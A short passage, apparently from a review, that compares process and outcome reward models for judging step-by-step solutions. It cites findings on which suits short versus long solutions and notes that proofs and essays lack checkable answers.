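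The two sides partly agree. Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative process reward model when solutions are short, labels are clean and answers are needed quickly. Lightman and colleagues found their gain in a similar setting. For long solutions in which mistakes are often corrected along the way, Lee and colleagues recommend an outcome reward model. They tested only questions whose answers a program can check. Proofs and essays have no such answers to supply labels, so someone has to judge the reasoning under either method.
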